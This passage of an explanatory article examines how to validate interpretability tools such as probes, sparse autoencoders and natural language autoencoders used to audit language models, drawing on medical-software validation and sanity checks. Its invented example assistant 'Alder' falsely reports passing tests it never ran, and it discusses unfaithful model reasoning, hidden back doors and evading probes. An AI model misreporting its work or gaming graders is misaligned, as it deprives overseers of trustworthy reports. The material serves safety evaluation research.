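# What Would Validate an Interpretability Tool Used in Deployment

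## What interpretability tools read and what they are used for

An interpretability tool is a method, and the software that runs it, for drawing conclusions about an AI model from the model's internal state. Most of these tools work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Nobody writes down the procedure by which a language model turns a question into an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability research tries to work out those mechanisms, or at least some facts about them.

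Developers have begun to rely on interpretability tools. Google runs small classifiers on Gemini's internal state to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, using findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with the help of a tool that turns internal states into English, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A mistaken reading in settings like these can lead a developer to release a faulty model or withhold a sound one.

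### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the standard account of how one is put together. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose "heads" move information from one token's position to another's, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts take the current list as input and add their result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream:

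residual stream after layer L = embedding + everything that layers 1 to L have added

The model multiplies the final list by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. A model with 60 layers and a residual stream 8,000 numbers wide computes 60,000 activations on a 1,000-token prompt, or 480 million numbers. Some of these numbers carry information that appears nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked about the capital of the state containing Dallas, internally represented Texas on the way to the answer "Austin", though the word "Texas" was in neither the question nor the answer. Interpretability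 tools are meant to find intermediate steps like this.

### Why outputs can mislead

The obvious alternative is to read what the model writes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, makes the usual distinction between black-box methods, which monitor only the model's output tokens, and white-box methods, which inspect its activations. Black-box monitoring has become more attractive since models started writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It works well if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps correspond to the mechanism that produced the answer.

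A model's explanation of how it reached an answer often does not match the computation it performed. After Claude added 36 and 59 without showing its work, it said it had carried the one, as taught in school. When Anthropic's researchers traced the computation, they found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. This mismatch is not a sign of deception, because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but learned to do arithmetic in a different way. Other cases are harder to explain this way. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation of which the researchers found no internal trace. When a prompt contained a hint at the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would justify it.

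Newer reasoning models state their reasoning more faithfully, though *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that it is still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which measures faithfulness in reasoning models, cites work showing that a chain of reasoning can look faithful and still leave out a factor that drove the answer. Someone may also have trained a model to withhold information, in which case the model's own account is the least likely place to find it.

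However, relying on an interpretability tool instead of the model's own account requires trusting the tool. In the cosine example, the evidence that no calculation took place is that the tool found none, and Anthropic says the tool captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and puts out a score for one property. To build one, Kramár and colleagues start from prompts that carry a label, cyberattack or harmless, run them through the model, and collect the activations at a middle layer. In the plainest version the probe averages the activations over all positions and learns a weight for each entry:

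score = σ(w · average activation + b)

Here w and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system flags the prompt. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. But whoever trains the probe must know in advance what to look for and have examples of it. Sharkey and colleagues add that probes detect correlations. For example, a probe trained on attack prompts full of security jargon may have learned to detect the jargon rather than the attacks.

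Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They are based on the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and represents more concepts than an activation has entries, so no single entry means anything by itself. An SAE approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

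An SAE outputs a list of numbered features and their strengths. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Errors can therefore arise in the decomposition or in the label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies, calls the features "potentially interpretable", and reports that differences in set-up make it hard to conclude how well the method works.

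The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as though it had come from the last layer. This produces a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method assumes that all layers encode information in the same coordinates, and in early layers the lists tend to be gibberish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* refines this method with the Jacobian lens, which first applies a correction matrix for each layer. The matrix is estimated by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change at that layer shifts the final one. Both lenses can only show what fits into single tokens.

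Circuit analysis aims to identify which parts of a model carry out a behaviour. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that represents the behaviour as pairs of prompts, one clean and one altered so that the right answer changes. The researcher runs the clean prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the altered prompt, and records how much the output changes. Components that change it a lot go into the circuit. The researcher then tests the circuit by ablating everything outside it, replacing each output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and checking whether the behaviour survives. The method produces a small diagram of the circuit and a faithfulness score.

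Steering changes a model's internal state as well as reading from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build steering vectors in the common way. They take the activations on a prompt stating that the model is being tested and subtract those on a matched control prompt to get a vector v. During a later run, they replace each activation h with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model's state towards "this is a test" and a negative α pushes it away. The output is ordinary text, which the researcher compares with the unsteered text. In a simpler example from Anthropic, Claude was completing a couplet and had planned to rhyme with "rabbit". When researchers injected the concept "green" at the end of the first line, the second line ended in "green" instead.

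An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in English, and answers in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build theirs from a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, add the activations at those positions, and then ask a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the right answer in each case because they had the source text.

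That recipe leaves some doubt about where an answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and then answering from that text, which reveals little that a reader of the transcript would not know. The question can also suggest its own answer. For example, if an oracle is asked whether the model has identified the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess even without reading the activation.

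### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets rid of both the question and the known answers. It has two modules, each starting as a copy of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor receives only that description and puts out a list of numbers, its estimate of the original activation. Training adjusts both modules to minimise the average of

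‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning more reward the closer the reconstruction comes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

The variance is the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

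This objective doesn't require the text to be true. The verbalizer is rewarded whenever the reconstructor can recover the right numbers, and a false sentence may help with that. For example, if the model is processing a passage about the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, which lowers the error. False claims of this sort did appear in the explanations. A private code between the two modules would satisfy the objective equally well, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text while FVE kept rising.

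The text stays readable because, before the main training, the researchers trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been told to imagine what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at that point in a passage. They also penalised drift during the later training. They acknowledge that the summaries bring in unknown biases, since the verbalizer has learned from one model's guesses about what goes on inside another. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it can also in principle infer things the activation does not contain. Probes and SAEs are simple enough to have much less room for invention, though they may miss information that a model stores in a more tangled form. A high FVE is good evidence that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but weak evidence for any one sentence in it.

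### Five uses of a reading

Sharkey and colleagues list broad goals for the field, from monitoring and modifying models to extracting knowledge from them. The uses around a model's release are narrower: suggesting hypotheses, corroborating another finding, monitoring a deployed model, blocking a release, and clearing a release. These uses need different evidence, so a reading that is good enough for one can be nearly worthless for another.

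In an invented case, a developer is reviewing Alder, a new coding assistant, and notices that it sometimes reports that its code passed tests it never ran. The reviewers run an NLA over those transcripts, and several descriptions mention an automatic grader that checks only the final report. The reviewers don't have to believe the descriptions at this stage, because they are using them only to suggest a hypothesis, and a wrong one wastes an afternoon. For this use, the tool's leads only need to prove useful more often than the ones reviewers would get from the transcripts alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend roughly this workflow. They read for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, then test the resulting idea with other, usually more resource-intensive methods.

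Next, a reviewer searches Alder's training data and finds that reports of passing tests did earn reward whether or not the tests had run. The team also wants evidence from the model itself, so it steers Alder away from the "grader" direction and finds that false reports become rarer. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same result would be likely if the hypothesis were wrong. If steering in a random direction reduces false reports just as much, the result adds no support. Tools can also agree when the hypothesis is wrong. An NLA and an activation oracle may agree about Alder because both are language models copied from Alder, and both can guess from the gist of a transcript.

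Suppose the developer releases Alder to a few customers with a probe that scores every session for false reports. The probe can misjudge individual sessions and still be useful for monitoring, depending on its error rates on real traffic. With a million sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 200 produces 5,000 wrongly flagged sessions, which may be acceptable if a larger model rechecks them but unworkable if people have to. The developer has to measure the error rates on sessions like Alder's, including very long ones and ones where the user tries to evade the probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones.

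Before the wider release, someone notices that an SAE feature labelled "deception" is active whenever Alder reports on tests, and so proposes blocking the release. The developer now needs to know whether the feature tracks deceiving, since it might instead track the topic of deception or the possibility of a false statement. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Looking at models without this fault would help. If the feature is just as active in an older assistant that always reported its tests correctly, its activity is no reason to block Alder. A mistaken block delays the release and costs money, though a cautious developer might accept a fair number of them.

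Finally the developer retrains Alder, the false reports stop, and the reviewers run every tool again and find nothing, which they cite as a reason to release. Clearing a release requires much stronger evidence than blocking one, because it means ruling out every fault that would matter rather than confirming a single fault. The developer would need to know how often the tools miss this kind of fault in models like Alder after similar retraining. Retraining may have changed how Alder encodes false reports, so that the old probe no longer detects them. A probe for false reports also gives no information about a hidden back door. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for specific concepts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that no tool of their type can put into words some of what a model encodes, such as the trigger of a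 back door. In that case the reviewers would get the same clean readout even if the fault were still there.

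## Software correctness and scientific validity

A clean readout like the one for Alder, the invented coding assistant, can mislead in two ways. The monitoring code may contain a bug, or it may work correctly but produce a number that has little to do with false reports. Engineers look for bugs through verification, which means showing that software computes what its specification requires. Validation means showing that the software's output supports the claim people make from it and the use they put it to.

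The specification for a deception probe can be as short as the formula for its score, with the layer and the learned numbers filled in. A programmer can verify the code against it by calculating a few scores independently and comparing them. But the word "deception" appears only in the probe's name, not in the specification, so no test against the specification can show that a high score is related to deception.

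Validating an interpretability tool means checking how well its output tracks the property the tool is named for (its construct validity) and whether that output supports the decision at hand. A probe that tracks deception but misses a fifth of the cases could help a reviewer choose which transcripts to read, but its results would be poor grounds for releasing a model. A probe that responds to security jargon has poor construct validity as a cyberattack detector, but it might still catch most attacks as long as attackers keep using the jargon.

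### The scheme for medical software

Medical regulators face a similar problem with software that makes a diagnosis from a scan or sensor data. In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, agreed on a three-part scheme for evaluating such software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as guidance the same year. The FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017) defines each part with a question, and the last column below adds a counterpart for a deception probe.

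| Part of the scheme | Question for medical software | Counterpart for a deception probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid clinical association | Does the output correspond to the medical condition? | Do scores of this kind rise when a model deceives? |
| Analytical validation | Does the software turn input data into accurate, reliable and precise output? | Does the code read the right activations and compute the right score every time? |
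| Clinical validation | Does using the output achieve the intended purpose in the target population? | Does acting on the score catch deception in the sessions the developer will monitor? |

Analytical validation includes verification, in which the manufacturer shows that the software meets its specification. Because software can meet a bad specification, the manufacturer also has to show that the specification fits users' needs and the intended use.

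The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, adopted the same scheme. Its *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) describes an app that scores a person's sleep from a phone's motion sensor and microphone. The manufacturer also wants to use the score to predict whether a patient with sleep apnoea will benefit from a breathing machine. Ordinary software tests can confirm that the app calculates its score reliably, and the literature firmly connects sleep quality with general well-being. But the link between sleep quality and the success of the treatment is not well established, so the manufacturer has to test it on existing patient data.

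The MDCG also wants manufacturers to consider repeating the clinical validation at every new software release, and to give written reasons if they don't repeat it. Probe developers have a further reason to repeat it, because retraining the model can put a probe out of date even if the probe's code hasn't changed.

In the United States the scheme is now only a way of organising evidence. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), reports that the FDA withdrew the guidance in January 2026 without publishing a reason, and that the guidance had never changed what manufacturers must submit. The comparison with medicine is also weak because doctors can often establish the right answer independently. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example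 of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible marks, so eye specialists can grade the same photographs. Nobody can grade an activation for deception by looking at it. A developer has to take the labels from the model's behaviour or from how the training examples were constructed, and mistakes in the labels then pass into the tool.

### Validating a use

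People often speak of a "validated tool", as if validation were a certificate that the tool carries from one job to the next. Whether that makes sense depends on what validity is. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe two accounts. On the correspondence account, validity belongs to the instrument or its results: a thermometer is valid because temperature causes its reading. On the argument-based account, which comes from psychological and educational testing, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two as compatible, and use the argument-based account to work out what a benchmark result entitles anyone to conclude. They write the structure of such a conclusion as

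M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. The procedure has four steps. State the inference exactly, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. If the narrower inference is too weak to be useful, go round again with new evidence.

Suppose Alder's developer has a deception probe that sorts lies from honest statements with 99% accuracy on examples it was not trained on. The most modest conclusion is that the probe would do about as well on further examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalization inference. Its conditions are well understood. The test examples must play no part in training, be drawn independently from a single distribution, and be numerous enough. Concluding that a particular customer's session contains a lie also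 requires assuming that the labels marked deception and nothing else, and that customers' sessions resemble the examples. Concluding that Alder is safe to release requires still more, including some reason to think that deception is the fault to worry about.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions write a Validity Case, which states the claim the institution relies on, the evidence for it, the limits of its application, and what follows if the justification fails, such as a narrower permitted use. They are writing about AI judgments of people, for example in hiring, but the format would suit a probe just as well.

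### A deception probe that detects money

A correct program can still fail validation. Suppose the developer built the probe from 2,000 short conversations. In 1,000 of them the model lies, and all the lies happen to be about money, such as padded invoices, hidden fees and false bank balances. In the other 1,000 the model is honest, and the subject is cooking, travel or software. The developer trains the probe on 1,600 conversations chosen at random and tests it on the remaining 400, which gives the 99% accuracy. The code passes every unit test, and a second laboratory runs it and gets the same scores to the last decimal place, but the probe has learned to detect conversations about money instead of lies.

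The accuracy figure cannot reveal this. Let D be 1 if the model lies and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be 1 if the subject is money and 0 otherwise. In all 2,000 conversations D = T. Whatever the probe predicts, then,

share of predictions equal to D = share of predictions equal to T

so its accuracy as a lie detector is also its accuracy as a money detector. Collecting 20,000 more conversations in the same way would leave the equation in place. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point: if two explanations agree on everything observable, more observations of the same kind cannot decide between them. They also note that splitting one dataset at random can put the same artefact into both halves, which is what happened here.

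The developer needs the two combinations that are missing, honest talk about money and lies about other things. Invented results for such a test might look like this:

| Share of conversations flagged | About money | About other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model lies | 99% | 6% |
| Model is honest | 95% | 1% |

The original examples fill only the top left and bottom right cells, and the probe looks excellent on those. Filling all four cells shows that its score depends on the subject and hardly at all on honesty.

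Some simpler checks would also have raised suspicion. The developer could train an ordinary text classifier that sees only the words of the conversation. If it also reaches 99%, passing the test doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the probe may be picking up whatever the classifier picks up. The developer could also run the probe on many ordinary documents and read the highest-scoring ones, which would include tax guides and bank statements. A third check is to train a second probe to detect money and compare its weights with the first probe's. If the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction, the probes measure almost the same thing. Finally, the developer could steer Alder along the probe's direction and see whether it begins to lie or to talk about prices.

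A popular check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and confirm that its accuracy falls to about 50%. This check would not expose the problem with the money probe. The probe would pass because the two groups of conversations really do differ, though not in the way the developer had in mind.

Adding the missing conversations and retraining removes this shortcut, but there may be others. Perhaps the model lied only when instructed to, so the new probe detects the instruction, or perhaps the lies were shorter, so it detects length. The developer builds construct validity by thinking of rival explanations and ruling them out, but one that nobody thought of could still be correct.

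### Reading the wrong layer

Suppose the developer did all this well, and the new probe reads layer 30, works on subjects that were not in its training data, and catches 90% of lies in a realistic test. Another team then writes the monitoring service. Some software libraries return a model's activations as a list with the embedding as item 0, so item 30 is the output of the thirtieth layer. Other code numbers the layers from 0, so "layer 30" is the thirty-first layer. The team mixes up the two conventions, so the service reads one layer too late.

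Reading an activation from the wrong layer doesn't crash the software, because the activation has the right length and the score still lies between 0 and 1. Each layer only adds to the running total in the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar numbers and the probe still catches the obvious cases. Suppose it now catches 60% of lies. The team's dashboard shows fewer flags than expected, which makes Alder look more honest than it is. The validation study was sound, but it tested a different computation from the one the service runs.

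Verification would find the bug in minutes. The developer saves 50 prompts and their scores from the validation study, runs the prompts through the live service, and checks that the new scores match the saved ones to within rounding error. This requires no theory of deception. The developer has to repeat the check whenever someone updates the library, changes the model's numerical precision or alters how the service stores activations, since any of these can shift the scores without raising an error.

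A bug can also spoil the validation study itself. If an indexing mistake had made the research code read the wrong layer, the developer might have found weak results and concluded that Alder doesn't represent deception in a form a simple probe can read. Weak results are hard to interpret until somebody has verified the software that produced them.

### Running the tool where there is nothing to find

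Researchers will notice the money problem only if they think to look for a rival explanation. Negative controls depend less on suspecting the right one. The researcher runs the tool on a case where the property is absent, and if the tool reports the property anyway, the earlier findings become much weaker evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes, SAEs, feature attribution and even causal analyses can all yield plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a famous neuroscience control in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions predictive of social emotions. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing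 it against explicit alternatives such as "the probe detects money".

However, a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so different words still lead to different activations. The money probe might do quite well on an untrained copy of Alder by learning to recognise traces of words like "invoice". That would be a useful warning that the probe may not be detecting deception, since an untrained model cannot deceive anyone.

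An influential set of such controls for image classifiers comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels on which a classification depends. In the simplest version, each pixel's brightness is the gradient, or how much the classifier's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those from properly trained networks. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change a good deal in both tests.

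Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture even when every weight was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A viewer who saw a bird's outline in such a map would conclude that the network had found the bird.

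Looking at the maps turned out to be a bad way to judge them in general. With another method, integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, even though the map's positive and negative values had become unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began. Similarly, a reader can find a fluent English sentence from a natural language autoencoder convincing for reasons unrelated to the activation.

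### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to SAEs. They first made artificial data from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs of four designs on this data, setting the dictionary size and the number of active features to the true values. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well from a mostly wrong dictionary.

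Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so there the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions that were partly random:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature has a random direction that never changes. Training can only adjust when the feature is active.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what activates each feature, and training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
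- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

They trained all of these on activations from two small open models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and ran the tests that researchers usually cite as evidence for SAEs. In the interpretability test, one language model writes a label for a feature and a second uses the label to predict which texts activate it. The partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can classify texts, for example by sentiment or by a person's profession. The partly random versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping features can make the model answer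 that Paris is in Japan while still answering that its people speak French. The partly random versions scored slightly higher on this test, at 0.73 against 0.72.

These headline figures do not all come from the same baseline. The scores for one SAE design on one layer of Gemma show the differences:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
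| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The good probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well at editing but badly at probing. Across two SAE designs, two models and several kinds of baseline, full training did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training usually helps on these tests, though by much less than one would expect if random directions were worthless.

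The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Each dictionary entry can therefore learn a good part of a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the limit makes close alignment with any given feature practically impossible, but partial alignment may be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. The two fully frozen versions are stricter controls, although half of the SAE still learns in both.

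The study's main conclusion still holds despite this. A largely random dictionary can score highly on these tests, so Alder's developer could not cite high scores to show that the feature labelled "deception" corresponds to anything Alder uses. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, but they do not reject SAEs themselves.

### An NLA trained on false descriptions

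The training of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) begins with descriptions written by Claude, so one direct control is to start with false descriptions instead. In a 2026 experiment, researchers asked Claude to write statements that were related to each passage but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft had originated in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA starting from these false descriptions and another starting from normal ones.

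A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) does not show that an NLA's claims are true. After the initial training, the falsely started NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal one. By the end of reinforcement learning, it had reached 0.68 and the normal one 0.70, yet 99.3% of the falsely started NLA's claims were still implausible. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims on 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as implausible if it was false as a description of the passage. Nobody could grade the claims against what the model was computing.

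False text can probably rebuild an activation so well partly because some of the text is true. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even while making up the rest, and the last word seems to matter most. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary consistently with the passage. If passages about crafts reliably lead to false claims about pottery, the reconstructor can learn to map "pottery" to crafts.

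The same researchers found that training removes some kinds of bad content. In one run, every starting description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. In another, Claude used metaphors to work a love of Carthage into each description. Reinforcement learning removed the fixed sentence in fewer than 100 steps and almost all the metaphors in 200, presumably because they took up space and gave the reconstructor no information. But training did little to correct false statements that helped the reconstructor. In the NLA that started with false descriptions, the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

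This small experiment used one model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic's team had used for the same model. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore compares a tool that is nearly always wrong with one that is usually wrong, and it leaves open whether a false start could match an NLA whose claims were mostly true. Anthropic's NLA for a much larger model also confabulates, though less often. Even so, a developer who reports an FVE of 0.7 as evidence that an NLA's descriptions are true has to explain why a set of fabrications can score 0.68.

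### When the test is at fault

A researcher whose tool fails a control can reply that the test is at fault, and sometimes this is right. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defended Guided Backprop this way, using the same kind of images as the 2018 study. One of the datasets in that study consists of handwritten digits, with nothing else in each image. A map from a random network may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, while a map from a trained network should highlight it because that is the correct answer. The two maps will look alike even if the method is good.

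Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one task, they added a shape, such as a rectangle, to images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's. They conclude that plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass a properly designed check, so the check is too weak to choose between them.

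*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the most thorough examination of SAE tests. It audits six measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of them. As a positive control, a case in which the right answer is certainly present, Chanin used artificial data to build a perfect SAE, with the true features as its dictionary and their true strengths as its output. One measure, Spurious Correlation Removal, is supposed to show how well switching off SAE features can remove a bias from a classifier, such as the assumption that doctors are men. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs on this measure.

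Another measure, Targeted Probe Perturbation, tests whether switching off features damages the classifier for one profession and spares the classifiers for others. When the test switched off 50 or more features, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. Chanin also included features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, as a negative control. The scores followed the SAEs' true quality more closely on those features than on the ones the SAEs could have learned. He recommends against using either measure. If an SAE did no better than a random baseline on one of them, we would learn nothing about the SAE.

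The tests that Korznikov and colleagues used did better in the audit but still had problems. On artificial data, sparse probing scores generally rose with an SAE's true quality. But when the test used 16 features at a time, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on questions about single features, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on a single SAE, for the same layer of Gemma, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. The threshold for sparse probing with one feature was 0.035, slightly more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. For interpretability it was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. Some of the apparent equality between trained and partly random SAEs may therefore come from an insensitive test.

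Low noise also doesn't prove that a metric is good. An arbitrary function of the SAE's features would give the same score on every run but could still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing tests against ground truth, because both need a real language model, whose true features are unknown. The version of sparse probing that did best in his audit uses 113 datasets, while the standard version uses five.

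Running a positive control alongside the negative one helps show whether the fault lies in the probe or in the measure of its performance. Alder's developer could run the deception probe on a copy of Alder trained to give false reports and on an older assistant that always reported its tests correctly. If the performance measure does not distinguish the two models even when it is given the correct labels, the measure is faulty. If it does distinguish them, but the probe's scores are the same for both, the fault lies in the probe or its code.

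Anyone who defends the tool by blaming the measure for a failed control must also stop counting the tool's good scores on that measure as evidence for it. Those scores are usually why developers adopted the tool. Alder's reviewers can keep using it if they only want ideas about where to look. If they were relying on it to clear the release, they have lost their evidence, whether the tool or the measure was broken.

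## Ablation tests of whether an explanation is faithful

The ablation test in circuit analysis needs no outside labels. Researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, then check how much of the behaviour remains to judge whether the circuit faithfully explains what the model computes.

The best-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

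### The test step by step

The researchers measured how well the model does the task by taking its score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. They made the test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

They then proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass this information to a group called name movers, which ignore the repeated name and copy the other one to the output.

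To test the circuit, they ran the model on such sentences again and replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average. They did not ablate the MLPs, so the test covered only attention heads. The circuit scored 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's score.

Using an average is one of three common kinds of ablation:

- Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, because later layers may have come to rely on the component's usual output. If one entry is always about 5, setting it to 0 can disrupt computations that have nothing to do with the task.
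- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they have in common.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, usually a version of the original altered so that the right answer changes.

The choice of reference prompts matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences containing three different names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the replacement values would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit itself should compute.

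### The faithfulness score

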